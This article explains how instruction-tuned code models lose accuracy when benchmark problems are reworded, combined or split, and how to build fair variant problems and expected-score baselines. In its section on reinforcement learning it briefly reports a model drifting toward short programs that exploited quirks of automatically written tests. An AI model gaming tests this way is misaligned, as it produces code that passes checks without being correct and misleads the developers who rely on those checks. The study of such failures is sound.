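# How instruction-following code models fail when programming problems are reworded, combined or split

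## Instruction-following code models and the failures at issue

An instruction-following code model is a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary English. Programmers use such models to fill in functions, repair bugs and, increasingly, carry out whole software tasks. Researchers usually evaluate the models by giving them short programming problems and running the resulting code against tests. Research since 2024 has shown that a good score on these problems carries over to variations of them less well than one might expect. A model can solve a problem but fail when it is reworded, solve two problems but fail a task that combines them, or solve a problem but fail on a smaller piece of it.

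These failures are odd because the model seems to have the skill already. If a model cannot count the letters in one word, we learn little from its failure to count the letters in ten. So a failure counts as brittleness only when the model can handle the original wording or the parts.

### How a code model is made

Training starts with a very large body of text and source code. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from everything before it. This produces a base model, which continues text and code but has not been trained to do what a user asks. It can still write programs, because when the text so far consists of the first line of a function and a comment describing its purpose, the most likely continuation is the body of the function.

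Codex, an early OpenAI model, worked this way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained language models of up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They also showed that merely continuing text has limits, because Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when examples with subtle bugs came before the problem. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap grew with model size.

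Developers usually get a base model to follow instructions by training it on pairs of requests and good answers, which is called instruction tuning. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this stage as turning knowledge the model mostly already has into instruction-following behaviour. The team filters the training answers with a second model, which plays the user and runs the proposed code to see whether it works. If this description is right, tuning mainly changes how a model responds to requests and should not reduce its programming skill. That makes it interesting when a tuned model fails at something its base version does easily.

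Imitating good answers has a weakness of its own. As *CodeForge-MA* (2026) puts it, this kind of training rewards code that looks like the reference rather than code that runs. Many developers therefore add a further stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards:

1. The model writes a program for a task.
2. A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment, runs the program on a set of tests.
3. The training procedure turns the outcome into a reward and adjusts the model so that well-rewarded programs become more likely.

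*CodeScaler* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is pass or fail, while *CodeForge-MA* uses the fraction of tests passed. Either way, training rewards whatever passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. Without a penalty term to restrain training, the model in *CodeForge-MA* drifted towards very short programs that exploited quirks of the automatically written tests.

Training for general-purpose models follows the same order. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes instruction tuning followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning. The developers preferred checkable rewards wherever a task had an objective check, and used a learned scoring model elsewhere.

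Qwen3-Coder-Next is a reasonable example of a current code model. It has 80 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at each step. Its developers started from an existing base model and continued its training on trillions of tokens, including code in 370 programming languages. They then applied supervised tuning, trained several specialists, some by reinforcement learning, and distilled the specialists' abilities back into a single model. They released both a base and an instruction-tuned version, which lets outsiders compare the two. But the Qwen Team mixed a small amount of instruction-following data into the training before the tuning stage, so a "base" model of 2026 may already have been trained on some requests and answers.

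### How HumanEval and MBPP test it

The best-known benchmark is HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released along with Codex. For each of its 164 problems, the model is given the name and inputs of a Python function and a docstring, the plain-English description at the top of a function, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function, which counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, 7.7 on average.

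Running the code matters because many different programs can do the same job, and textual similarity is a poor guide to whether a program is correct. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution (a program known to be correct) more closely than correct ones did.

The HumanEval problems were written by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, which already contained answers to many published problems. The presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data is called contamination, and it can let a model pass a programming test by recalling answers. Writing new problems avoided this in 2021, but Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, point out that public repositories now contain HumanEval solutions too.

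The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's single answer passes all the tests. It is one case of a more general measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. A model's answers normally vary from run to run, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this estimate over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

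Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the fraction of correct answers. Xia and colleagues take a shortcut that is now common. They turn off random sampling, so the model always picks the most likely next token, and judge the single answer it produces.

A code model's success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one answer per problem, but with 100 answers per problem it produced at least one correct program for 70.2%. Saying that a model "can solve" a problem is therefore imprecise unless the number of attempts is given. A model that solves a problem six times in ten will sometimes pass the original and fail a fair rewording by chance alone.

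In the same year, Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). They collected its 974 short problems from crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python. The description is typically one sentence long, and each problem comes with three tests, which the model sees in the prompt. The reference solutions average 6.8 lines.

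Some of these descriptions were flawed. One requested a function to "count the number of squares in a rectangle", which could mean several things. Austin and colleagues went through part of the set, fixed ambiguous text, odd function inputs and mismatched tests, and kept 426 problems. On 100 problems that appear in both sets, the same model scored 63% on the original versions and 79% on the edited ones. Anyone who rewrites test problems can just as easily introduce flaws that lower a score, and then wrongly blame the model for the drop.

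### One problem and its variants

One HumanEval problem, `vowels_count`, is small enough to show all the failures at issue. The function takes a word and returns the number of vowels in it. The letters a, e, i, o and u always count, and y counts only at the end of the word. The docstring has two examples: "abcde" gives 2 and "ACEDY" gives 3. A correct program can be very short:

```python
def vowels_count(word):
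    w = word.lower()
    return sum(ch in "aeiou" for ch in w) + w.endswith("y")
```

Capital letters count as well, but the docstring's prose doesn't mention them, so the reader has to infer this from the example "ACEDY". The reference solution, which Artificial Analysis' *HumanEval Question 64* reproduces, checks for both upper and lower case. In 2021, Chen and colleagues printed eight randomly drawn Codex answers to the problem. All eight are wrong, and none counts capitals. Four count y wherever it occurs, three ignore it, and one returns zero for every word.

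Xia and colleagues used this problem as a seed, an existing test problem from which to make new ones, for their test suite EvoEval. The lowercase variant in the table below and the idea of pairing vowels with planets are theirs. The rewording, the split and the exact form of the planet task were made up for illustration.

| Version | What the function must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Count a, e, i, o, u in a word, plus a y at the end | "ACEDY" gives 3 |
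| Reworded | "Report how many letters of the word are vowels. Capitals and small letters count alike. Treat y as a vowel only if it comes last." | "ACEDY" gives 3 |
| One requirement changed | As the seed, but count only lowercase vowels | "ACEDY" gives 0 |
| Combined | Given two planets, list the vowel count of each planet orbiting between them, from the Sun outwards | Mercury and Uranus give 2, 2, 1, 3, 2 |
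| Split, first part | Count a, e, i, o, u in either case and ignore y | "ACEDY" gives 2 |
| Split, second part | Return 1 if the word ends in y in either case, otherwise 0 | "ACEDY" gives 1 |

Rewording a problem changes its description but not the required program, so the old tests still apply and a model that passed before should pass again. This holds only if the new description omits no requirements. In the vowel problem, just dropping the "ACEDY" example from the docstring would leave it unclear whether capitals count. A model that ignored capitals would then fail the tests because the description was incomplete.

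Changing a requirement is a different operation because it changes which program is correct, even though the two texts may look almost identical. Under the seed's rule, "Alone" has three vowels, and the software company MacPaw includes that example in the tests for its Swift version of the problem. If only lowercase vowels count, the answer is 2. A model that reproduces a remembered solution to the seed will produce a program that returns 3, so the variant helps show whether a model is following the text or recalling a solution.

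A combined problem needs the solutions of two or more seeds. The planet task draws on another HumanEval problem, `bf`, whose function takes two planet names and returns the planets whose orbits lie between them. For Mercury and Uranus, those are Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The new function has to find these planets, keep them in order and count the vowels in each name. If a model solves both seeds but fails the combined problem, it presumably has difficulty combining the solutions.

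Even so, a combined problem may test less of each seed than it appears to. A program that omitted the rule about names ending in y would still pass every test of the planet task, because Mercury is the only planet whose name ends in y and, as the innermost planet, it never lies between two others.

Splitting breaks the seed problem into smaller ones. Each of the two parts in the table is easier than the seed, at least for a person, and their results add up to the seed's answer. A model that solves the seed should also solve both parts. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model that fails to do so may have recalled the whole solution from its training data without understanding the parts in a way that generalises.

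### The 2024 finding and the position in late 2026

Xia and colleagues tested 51 models on EvoEval. When they reworded the HumanEval descriptions, almost all the instruction-tuned models lost accuracy, while the base models as a group did not. Models also often failed on combinations of problems they had solved separately, and on parts of problems they had solved whole. Xia and colleagues described the "brittleness" of instruction-following models and suspected that the tuned models were fitted too closely to HumanEval's exact text. However, the contrast they reported between base and tuned models concerns rewording. The eight models they examined in detail on combined and split problems were all instruction-tuned, so those results alone cannot show that tuning caused the failures.

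HumanEval and MBPP have since become effectively saturated, according to Fang, He and colleagues in *CODEWALK* (2026), with frontier models scoring above 90%. At that level the scores barely separate one strong model from another. Only the strongest models have reached this ceiling, and only on general problems. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters start out between about 43% and 80% on HumanEval. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports single-attempt scores from 32.9% to 87.1% for fifteen current models writing code for finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate physical structures.

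Much of the attention has moved to agents, models that can run commands, read the results and try again. Agents now finish long software tasks. Even Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is fairly small by current standards, resolves about 71% of the real GitHub issues in the SWE-bench Verified test. During its reinforcement learning, its average number of steps per task grew from 50 to 130.

Changes in surface form can still cause models of this generation to fail. The Qwen Team tested whether ten models could issue commands in the formats of five coding tools, and some did very well with one tool and very badly with another. The test measured the ability to follow a format, which is narrower than the ability to write a correct program.

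There is clearer evidence that models still struggle with combined problems on newer benchmarks. Fang and colleagues build tasks by joining existing problems, each with its own automatic check, and every frontier model they tested loses accuracy as the number of joined problems grows. The loss is larger than separate failures on the individual problems would predict. Their tasks differ more from HumanEval than EvoEval's did, and include repairing several bugs in one code base and completing proofs that a program is correct.

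## Building fair test problems and setting the expected score

A lower score on reworded, combined or split problems is evidence of brittleness only if the new problems are sound and the drop is larger than chance would produce. Both are easy to misjudge. Testing for brittleness takes six steps: choose seed problems, transform them, write reference solutions and tests, check the result, run the model, and compare its score with the score expected if the model were not brittle.

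### Choosing the seeds

Most testers take their seed problems from HumanEval or MBPP. These problems are short enough to check by hand, and current models can solve most of them, but they may also have appeared in a model's training data (contamination). If a model has memorised the solutions to two seeds, its failure to combine them may only show that it never had the skills the seeds were meant to test. Newer or harder seeds reduce this risk, but checking them takes more expertise.

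Well-known seed problems can also be faulty. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, but leaves out HumanEval/32 and Mbpp/590 because their reference solutions fail the hidden tests in its set-up. Running every reference solution through the grader before transforming any problems would catch such failures.

Combined problems also need a rule for pairing. Xia and colleagues combined only seeds that take the same type of input, so that the result would make sense. In a second set, they chained problems so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. They wrote two versions of each HumanEval description by hand, one for each position in the chain, and randomly joined matching versions into 1,074 problems. Failures on these chains are easier to interpret than failures on the first set, where GPT-4,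 the OpenAI model that wrote the problems, blended the two ideas and may have added some logic of its own.

### Rewording without changing the task

Rewordings take the least work to make because the old reference solution and tests still apply, so Xia and colleagues could reword all 164 HumanEval problems but made only 100 of each kind of variant that needed a new program. However, the longer rewordings could also include extra hints, and the shorter ones could drop examples that did not illustrate an edge case, so the longer versions may be easier than the originals and the shorter ones harder.

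Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, controlled the rewording more tightly. They had a model write five paraphrases of each question, told it to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, and left the answer options in their original order. Their questions were multiple-choice, but a tester can apply the same design to code by keeping the function's name, inputs and examples unchanged and rewording only the prose. Using several paraphrases of each seed problem also helps to distinguish a general weakness from a failure caused by one unlucky phrase.

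### Three ways to make a new problem

If the required program changes, the tester needs a new reference solution and new tests. EvoEval, HumanEval Pro and BenchEvolver each produce these with a language model, but in a different order and with different checks.

For EvoEval, Xia and colleagues used this procedure:

1. GPT-4 receives a seed and an instruction, for example to change one requirement, and writes a new problem.
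2. GPT-4 solves the problem and supplies test inputs. Running its solution on them gives the expected outputs.
3. GPT-4 uses these results to add or correct examples in the description, then solves the revised problem again.
4. If the two solutions give different outputs, GPT-4 rewrites the description and the check starts over.
5. Once the solutions agree, a person examines the problem and its solution and corrects any remaining faults. The researchers then generate further tests, which brings the combined problems to about 52 each.

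The check assumes that two attempts at a clear problem should agree, so a disagreement suggests that the text is ambiguous. The check is cheap to run and needs no second model. But because GPT-4 writes both solutions, it can misread the text the same way twice, and then only the person in the last step can catch the error. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, and it may have an advantage on descriptions it wrote.

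Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*, built harder problems from existing ones. They gave the model DeepSeek-V2.5 an existing problem and its solution, and asked for a new problem that requires several calls to the original function. The model also wrote test inputs and a candidate reference solution. The researchers ran the candidate, traced each error by hand, fixed the solution or the problem description, and ran it again. For HumanEval Pro, 64.0% of the solutions passed in the first round, 98.8% in the second and all of them in the third. For MBPP Pro, 84.7% passed in the first round. I would not trust a generated set that nobody had checked, though today's models would presumably do better.

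Each HumanEval Pro prompt contains both a seed problem and a new problem, and the model has to write both functions. Because the new problem is deliberately more complex, a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model has trouble using its own solution. A simple control is to supply a correct seed function and ask only for the new one. If the model still fails, the added logic is probably too hard for it.

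*BenchEvolver* (2026) reverses the usual order by changing the reference solution before the problem description. A model alters the program so that the old method no longer suffices, writes a description to match, and runs the new program to get the expected outputs. In one seed problem, the task is to count the arrays that have the same differences between consecutive elements as a given array and stay within certain bounds. Every such array is the original shifted by a constant, so the solution only has to find the range of allowed shifts. The new version replaces subtraction with XOR, an operation on the binary digits of two numbers. The allowed values no longer form one continuous range, so the program needs a different algorithm.

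Starting from the program helps because a running program has definite outputs, whereas a description written first may have no correct solution or several. The description can still fail to match the program, so *BenchEvolver* compares outputs from three sources on the public examples: the reference solution, a slow but simple program written from the description alone, and a model that predicts the outputs from the description. If they disagree, the system attempts a repair, and it discards the problem after three failed repairs. Scientific problems rarely allow a slow, simple solution, so a model instead tries to solve the task from the description alone, and its best attempt must pass at least half the tests.

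When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the solution first, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid, compared with 79.3% when it wrote the description first. This favours starting from the solution, but another language model judged validity. Keeping a record of the generator's earlier attempts also mattered, as validity fell to 86.2% without it.

*BenchEvolver* also keeps only problems on which the target models do worse than on the seed. This is reasonable for building a hard benchmark, but part of the drop in scores then comes from the selection. Some problems will look hard only because the models were unlucky in their few attempts, usually four each. Running the models again on the selected problems would remove that error. The new problem also needs a stronger algorithm, so failing it is not brittleness in the sense used here, even if the problem is fair.

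Fang and colleagues join existing problems automatically, without a language model, after checking that every part is still unsolved in the combined task and that a joint reference solution passes the grader.

### When the problem is at fault

Incomplete descriptions, like the vowel problem without its "ACEDY" example, also occur in published test sets. One MBPP Pro problem is to compute the total and average volume of "a list of cones with their respective radii and heights". DeepseekCoder-V2-instruct wrote a function that takes each cone as a pair of numbers. The tests supply each cone as a Python dictionary with the keys "radius" and "height", a format that isn't in the description, so the program crashes. Yu and colleagues list this as an example of a model using the wrong variable type, but I would blame the incomplete description.

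In another of their examples, the task is to count how many numbers must change so that every row and column of a two-dimensional array reads the same in both directions. One test has rows of eight, seven and five numbers. GPT-4o's program crashed because it only handled rows of equal length. The expected answer is 7, which fits a program that ignores every column after the fifth, but the description GPT-4o included with its code doesn't mention such a rule.

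Running the reference solution cannot expose faults like these, because the expected outputs came from that same solution. It will pass even if it relies on assumptions that the problem description doesn't state. A better check is to have a person or a different model solve the problem from the description alone.

Some odd failures are caused by the model rather than the problem. In a third example, a model wrote a good function but called it `all_prefixes_of_strings` instead of the specified `all_prefixes_for_list`. The answer failed because the tests could not find the function. This is a failure to follow instructions, but it isn't evidence about the model's ability to combine solutions. A tester who wants to distinguish the two should record wrong names separately.

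A few faulty test problems can produce a convincing but false result. Suppose a model solves 90% of the seeds and rewording has no effect on it. If 5 of 100 reworded descriptions omit something the tests require, its expected score falls to about 85.5%. For comparison, the instruction-tuned models tested by Xia and colleagues lost an average of 3.4% on the longer rewordings and 4.0% on the shorter ones.

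Faulty tests can also make a model look better than it is. In *CodeAssay* (2026), an audit of coding tasks, reviewers found 59 test sets that accepted a wrong program and 7 tasks whose reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. Regrading the same programs after repairs changed 170 of 1,890 verdicts, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. These changes nearly cancel out in an average score, but not in most measures of brittleness, which depend on which seeds the model solved.

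Reading tasks and running them reveal different faults. The audit in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of software-engineering tasks for agents, used both methods. First, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. Separately, four combinations of agent and model attempted every task, and another model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, only 15 of which were among the 161. The faults included tests that contradicted the instructions and tests that required names or files the instructions never gave.

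Inspecting failures is a good use of limited time, especially when several strong models fail the same variant. But inspecting only failures will mostly turn up reasons to raise the score. The seeds and a sample of passes need the same scrutiny.

Repairs can introduce new faults. In *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of a scientific coding benchmark, a second expert rechecked every approved fix. One correction led to redesigned tests for six later subproblems. Five reference results had changed because the same code gave different values in a newer software environment. Seeds and variants should therefore run with the same library versions.

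### Running the model

The grader should allow for correct programs that differ from the reference solution. Xia and colleagues accept decimal answers within a millionth of the expected value and write special checks for problems with several right answers. Their time limit is one second or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

Running the seeds and their variants under the same conditions is just as important. Yu and colleagues ran HumanEval Pro themselves but used published HumanEval scores where these existed. The HumanEval score for OpenAI's o1-mini is 97.6% in their main table but 96.2% in the text. The difference is small compared with the gap they report, but it could matter in a study of rewordings, where the effects are only a few points.

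How many times the model should attempt each problem depends on the available compute and the purpose of the test. A single answer with random sampling switched off takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. Ten or twenty sampled answers also show roughly how reliably the model solves each problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated answers and advises against changing the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to make scores less variable.

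### The independence baseline

Even a model with no difficulty combining solutions will score lower on combined problems, because there is more to get wrong. Suppose it solves each of two parts with probability p, and success on one has no bearing on success on the other. The chance that it solves both is then p × p. For N parts it is

expected score = p^N

If a model solves 90% of single parts, this gives an expected score of 81% for two parts, 73% for three and 35% for ten. A score of 80% on pairs would therefore be about as expected, even though it is ten points below the score on single problems. If the parts have different success rates, the expected score is the product of those rates.

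*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) applies this baseline to school mathematics. Each test item contains two questions, and the second uses a number that comes from the answer to the first. The expected score is the model's accuracy on the first questions times its accuracy on the second questions, and the "reasoning gap" is the difference between the actual and expected scores. Accuracy on the second questions is measured using the modified versions in the test rather than the originals. The same precaution makes sense for code, since changing a part's inputs or wording may by itself make that part harder.

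*Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the comparison by counting attempts. A model with a 50% success rate needs two attempts on average to solve a problem, so two such problems combined should need four. The paper divides the average number of attempts for the combined problem by the product of the averages for its parts. A ratio of 1 matches independence, and a higher ratio means that combining the problems made them harder.

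The formula p^N assumes independence, however, and uses only an average. An average of 90% could mean that the model solves every problem nine times in ten, or that it always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth. The table gives the expected scores for three large pools of problems that all average 90%, assuming separate attempts at the parts are independent.

| Success rates in the pool | Random pairs | Pairs of equal difficulty | Groups of three, equal difficulty |
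|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem 90% | 81% | 81% | 73% |
| Half 100%, half 80% | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Nine-tenths 100%, one-tenth 0% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, pairing by difficulty puts the impossible problems together. They ruin only a tenth of the pairs, whereas random pairing spreads them over almost a fifth. In general, the expected score on pairs is the square of the average plus the covariance between the two parts' success rates:

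average of pᵢ × pⱼ = p² + Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The covariance is positive when easy parts tend to be paired with other easy parts, and negative when they tend to be paired with hard ones. Pairing by input type, as in EvoEval, might well make it positive, because problems that share an input type, such as lists of numbers, may also be similar in difficulty. If so, p² is too low an expected score. A model that scores 81% on pairs when it should score 90% has a problem with combinations, but testers would miss it if they used p² and expected only 81%.

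To account for which parts are paired, one can estimate each part's success rate from repeated attempts, multiply the rates within each combination, and average the products over the combinations. This expected score covers only the parts, so any extra logic that joins them needs its own test.

Split problems have a similar baseline. If solving a seed requires solving both of its parts, a model that solves the seed 90% of the time should solve each part at least that often. It should therefore solve both parts, in separate attempts, at least 81% of the time. For a reworded problem, the expected score is the model's score when it attempts the original again.

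### Comparing like with like

Another approach is to score only the combinations whose parts the model has solved, which excludes those it had little chance of solving. Xia and colleagues report a composition percentage, the share of these combinations that the model solves as a whole. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) instead reports a "compositionality gap", the share that the model fails although it can solve every step.

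The expected composition percentage is 100% only if the model always solves a seed that it has solved once. Suppose, as in the pool above, that the model always solves half the seeds and solves the rest 80% of the time. The seeds that pass a first attempt will pass a second one about 91% of the time, and a random pair of them will both pass about 83% of the time. A composition percentage of 83% would therefore not be evidence that the model struggles with composition.

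Each part is therefore worth retesting alone, with fresh attempts, when the combined problem is tested. The share of combinations whose parts all pass the retest is a fair estimate of the expected score, and it needs no formula. Turning off random sampling does not remove the need for a retest. A repeated prompt will then give the same answer, but the result on a borderline problem may still change between pass and fail when the prompt changes.

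Scoring a model only on combined problems whose parts it solved also tests each model on a different set of problems. Of EvoEval's 100 combined problems, GPT-4 had solved both seeds for 93 and Google's Gemini for only 46. Gemini's composition percentage therefore covers about half as many problems, and probably easier ones. To compare two models, a tester should use the combinations whose parts both solve.

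Scores on changed problems should be compared with scores on the same problems before the change. EvoEval built one of its sets by making one small change to the requirements of each problem, using 100 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The average score on this set was 5.0% lower than on all of HumanEval, but 24.0% lower than on the same 100 original problems, because those were easier than the rest.

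Matched problems also make it possible to see which results changed. Yu and colleagues sort problems into four groups by whether the model passed or failed the original and the new version. The two groups where the result changed are the informative ones. Suppose that, on 100 problems, a model fails 12 reworded versions whose originals it solved and solves 4 whose originals it failed, so its score drops eight points. If rewording made no difference, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. A split at least this uneven would then happen about 8% of the time, so the drop may be luck.

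*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of such luck: the variation in a model's answers to the same question, and the choice of questions. Collecting more answers per question reduces the first but not the second, so twenty answers to each of 50 problems still leave the uncertainty from using only 50 problems. Comparing results on the same questions can greatly reduce the second, because hard questions then affect both results.

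A null test checks the whole procedure on a case where there is no true difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. A study of brittleness can do the same by running the original problems twice and counting how many results change. If ten change without rewording, ten changes after rewording are not evidence that the rewording had an effect.

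### Intervals for small samples

Most of these tests have 50 to 200 problems, and scoring only solved parts leaves fewer. The usual 95% interval is the observed share s plus or minus 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where n is the number of problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula is unreliable at this scale. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With very few questions, the formula can give absurd results, such as an interval from 100% to 100% when a model solves 20 problems out of 20, which implies no uncertainty.

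Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95%. Common statistics software, including the Python library SciPy, computes it directly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for pass-or-fail data. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. In EvoEval's test of split problems, Gemini had solved 19 of the seeds and went on to solve both parts of 13. That is 68%, but the Wilson interval runs from 46% to 85%, which is too wide to say much about the model.

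The formula assumes that the problems are independent, but variants often are not. A model is likely to get similar results on five paraphrases of one seed, so 20 seeds with five paraphrases each carry less information than 100 seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, each with all its paraphrases, and measuring how much the result varies. EvoEval's 1,074 chained problems reuse at most 164 seeds, so an interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

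## Testing with reworded problems and small changes of requirement

Researchers alter the text of programming problems in three ways that are easy to confuse. They reword a description without changing its meaning, change one requirement so that a different program becomes correct, or make the description vague, contradictory or incomplete. Scores can fall in all three cases, but for different reasons.

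The HumanEval problem `intersperse` shows the difference. Its function takes a list and a number and inserts the number between neighbouring elements. The incomplete version below comes from *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026); the other variants are invented.

| Version | Description | Correct result for [1, 2, 3] and 4 | What a failure suggests |
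|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Insert the number between every two consecutive elements | [1, 4, 2, 4, 3] | The model cannot do the task |
| Reworded | Put the number in each gap between neighbouring elements | [1, 4, 2, 4, 3] | The model depends on the wording |
| One requirement changed | As the seed, but also add the number at the end | [1, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4] | The model recalled the old solution, or the new task is harder |
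| Incomplete | Insert the number into the list | Several are reasonable | The model guessed differently from the tester |
| Contradictory | As the seed, but keep the list the same length | None | Very little |

In practice the categories overlap. Akli and colleagues left the worked example in their incomplete version, so a careful reader can still work out where the number goes. Another of their incomplete problems omits only that a sort should be in ascending order, which most programmers would assume anyway. A problem with a missing detail can still be solved if the remaining text, including the examples, determines the answer.

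### Rewordings that keep the meaning

ReCode, a test suite from 2022, was an early large-scale attempt to measure this sensitivity. Its developers applied more than 30 kinds of automatic change to prompts from HumanEval and MBPP. They paraphrased docstrings, altered function names, changed the formatting and edited code already in the prompt, for example by renaming variables. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives two examples. InCoder-6B solved a problem but failed it once the docstring had been machine-translated into another language and back. CodeGen-16B failed on a different problem when only the function's name changed.

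The models were most sensitive to edits to the code in the prompt and less sensitive to paraphrases of the English. They were base models, so this kind of sensitivity arises even without instruction tuning.

ReCode's worst-case score gives a model credit for a problem only if it solves all five random variants for a given type of change, as *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) explains. A model can therefore score low even if wording has no effect on it. For example, a model that solves a problem nine times in ten, regardless of the wording, will solve five variants in a row only 59% of the time. The fair comparison is with how often the model solves the original problem in all of five sampled attempts.

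Some of the sensitivity to formatting may come from how models take in text and have little to do with whether they understand the task. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* used ReCode to compare 7-billion-parameter models. The model trained only on tokens did much worse when the formatting changed, while models trained at least partly on raw bytes remained stable.

NLPerturbator (2024) focused on variations that people produce in practice. It identified 18 categories, such as extra spaces, through a literature review and a survey of professionals who use code models. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) recounts one example in which repeating the word "it" led the model StarCoder to write incorrect code. This single case is weak evidence, since the problem may have been borderline for the model.

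### Different code is not necessarily wrong code

A reworded prompt often leads to different code that still works. Mastropaolo and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions of Java functions that they gave to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. According to Akli and colleagues, the paraphrasing changed the output in nearly half the cases and affected its correctness in 28%.

Paleyes and colleagues measured only how much the code changed. They introduced typos, swapped words for dictionary synonyms, or had a model paraphrase the prompt, and gradually increased the share of the text they altered. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answered each prompt five times. The researchers then scored the similarity of the programs' syntax trees, which represent code structure, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

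Typos had the largest effect. Similarity fell to about 0.3 at a typo rate of 60%, though a person could hardly read a prompt with that many typos. With synonyms and paraphrases, similarity fell quickly at first and then slowly. Similarity for Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed above 0.6 even at the highest rate of synonyms.

These results cannot show how many programs stopped working, because similarity does not reliably indicate correctness, as Chen and colleagues found with Codex. For example, a version of `vowels_count` that uses a loop has a different syntax tree from the one-line version but passes the same tests.

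Paleyes and colleagues compared three sets of problems: 20 well-known LeetCode exercises, 20 that appeared on the site in March 2025, and 22 open-ended tasks of their own. Changes to the prompt had the least effect on the well-known exercises, which the models had probably seen in training. On the researchers' own tasks, two answers to the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only about 0.7, and changing 10% of the prompt reduced this to below 0.5.

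Contamination can therefore make a model look robust, because it recognises an exercise from its training data despite the typos. It could also make the model look less robust if the model's recall depends on the exact text, as Xia and colleagues suspected with HumanEval. Including some problems published after the model was trained helps to check for both effects.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, did test correctness. They had a DeepSeek model rewrite the HumanEval descriptions in the style of developers with different moods and personalities, such as a frustrated beginner, without changing what the function must do. With 30 variants at each of three strengths, this gave 14,760 prompts. Fourteen open models wrote 16 programs per prompt, and each prompt's score gave more weight to the programs that the model considered more probable. For each strength d,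 stability is

E(d) = 1 − average of |score on original − score on variant|

and the overall measure is

( E(0.1) + 4 × E(0.2) + E(0.3) ) / 9

This measure has a maximum of 0.67, although Ma and colleagues describe it as a scale from 0 to 1. If rewording had no effect, every E would be 1 and the formula would give 6/9. The reported values run from about 0.40 to 0.65, so the best model is close to the maximum, even though it looks mediocre on the stated scale.

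The measure also gives a perfect stability score to a model that never solves anything, because its results never change. Because the measure uses absolute differences, it counts improvements and random variation between answers as instability. Repeating the original prompts would show how much of the measured instability is unrelated to wording.

Ma and colleagues conclude that stability and performance are largely independent, because the correlation between them (−0.43) was not statistically significant. This conclusion is too strong for a sample of only 14 models. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.88 to 0.25, so better models may still have a strong tendency to be less stable.

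### Small changes that alter the right answer

SUBTLE is the EvoEval set that makes one small change to each problem. The average score on it was 5.0% lower than on all of HumanEval but 24.0% lower than on the 100 HumanEval problems it was built from.

Suppose a model solves 60% of HumanEval and its relative losses match both averages. It then scores 57% on SUBTLE, which is 5% below its HumanEval score and 24% below its score on the seeds. It must therefore have solved 75% of the seeds, but only about 37% of the 64 problems that were not used as seeds. The unpaired comparison understates the loss because it shows a drop of 3 percentage points instead of 18.

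Comparing scores on SUBTLE with scores on all of HumanEval can even make a loss look like a gain. The base model Gemma 7B solved 31.7% of HumanEval and 40.0% of SUBTLE, but this does not mean that changing the requirements improved its programming. The same comparison probably understates the effect on strong models. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 83.5% on HumanEval to 82.0% on SUBTLE, Claude 3 from 82.3% to 81.0%, and GPT-4 from 82.3% to 76.0%.

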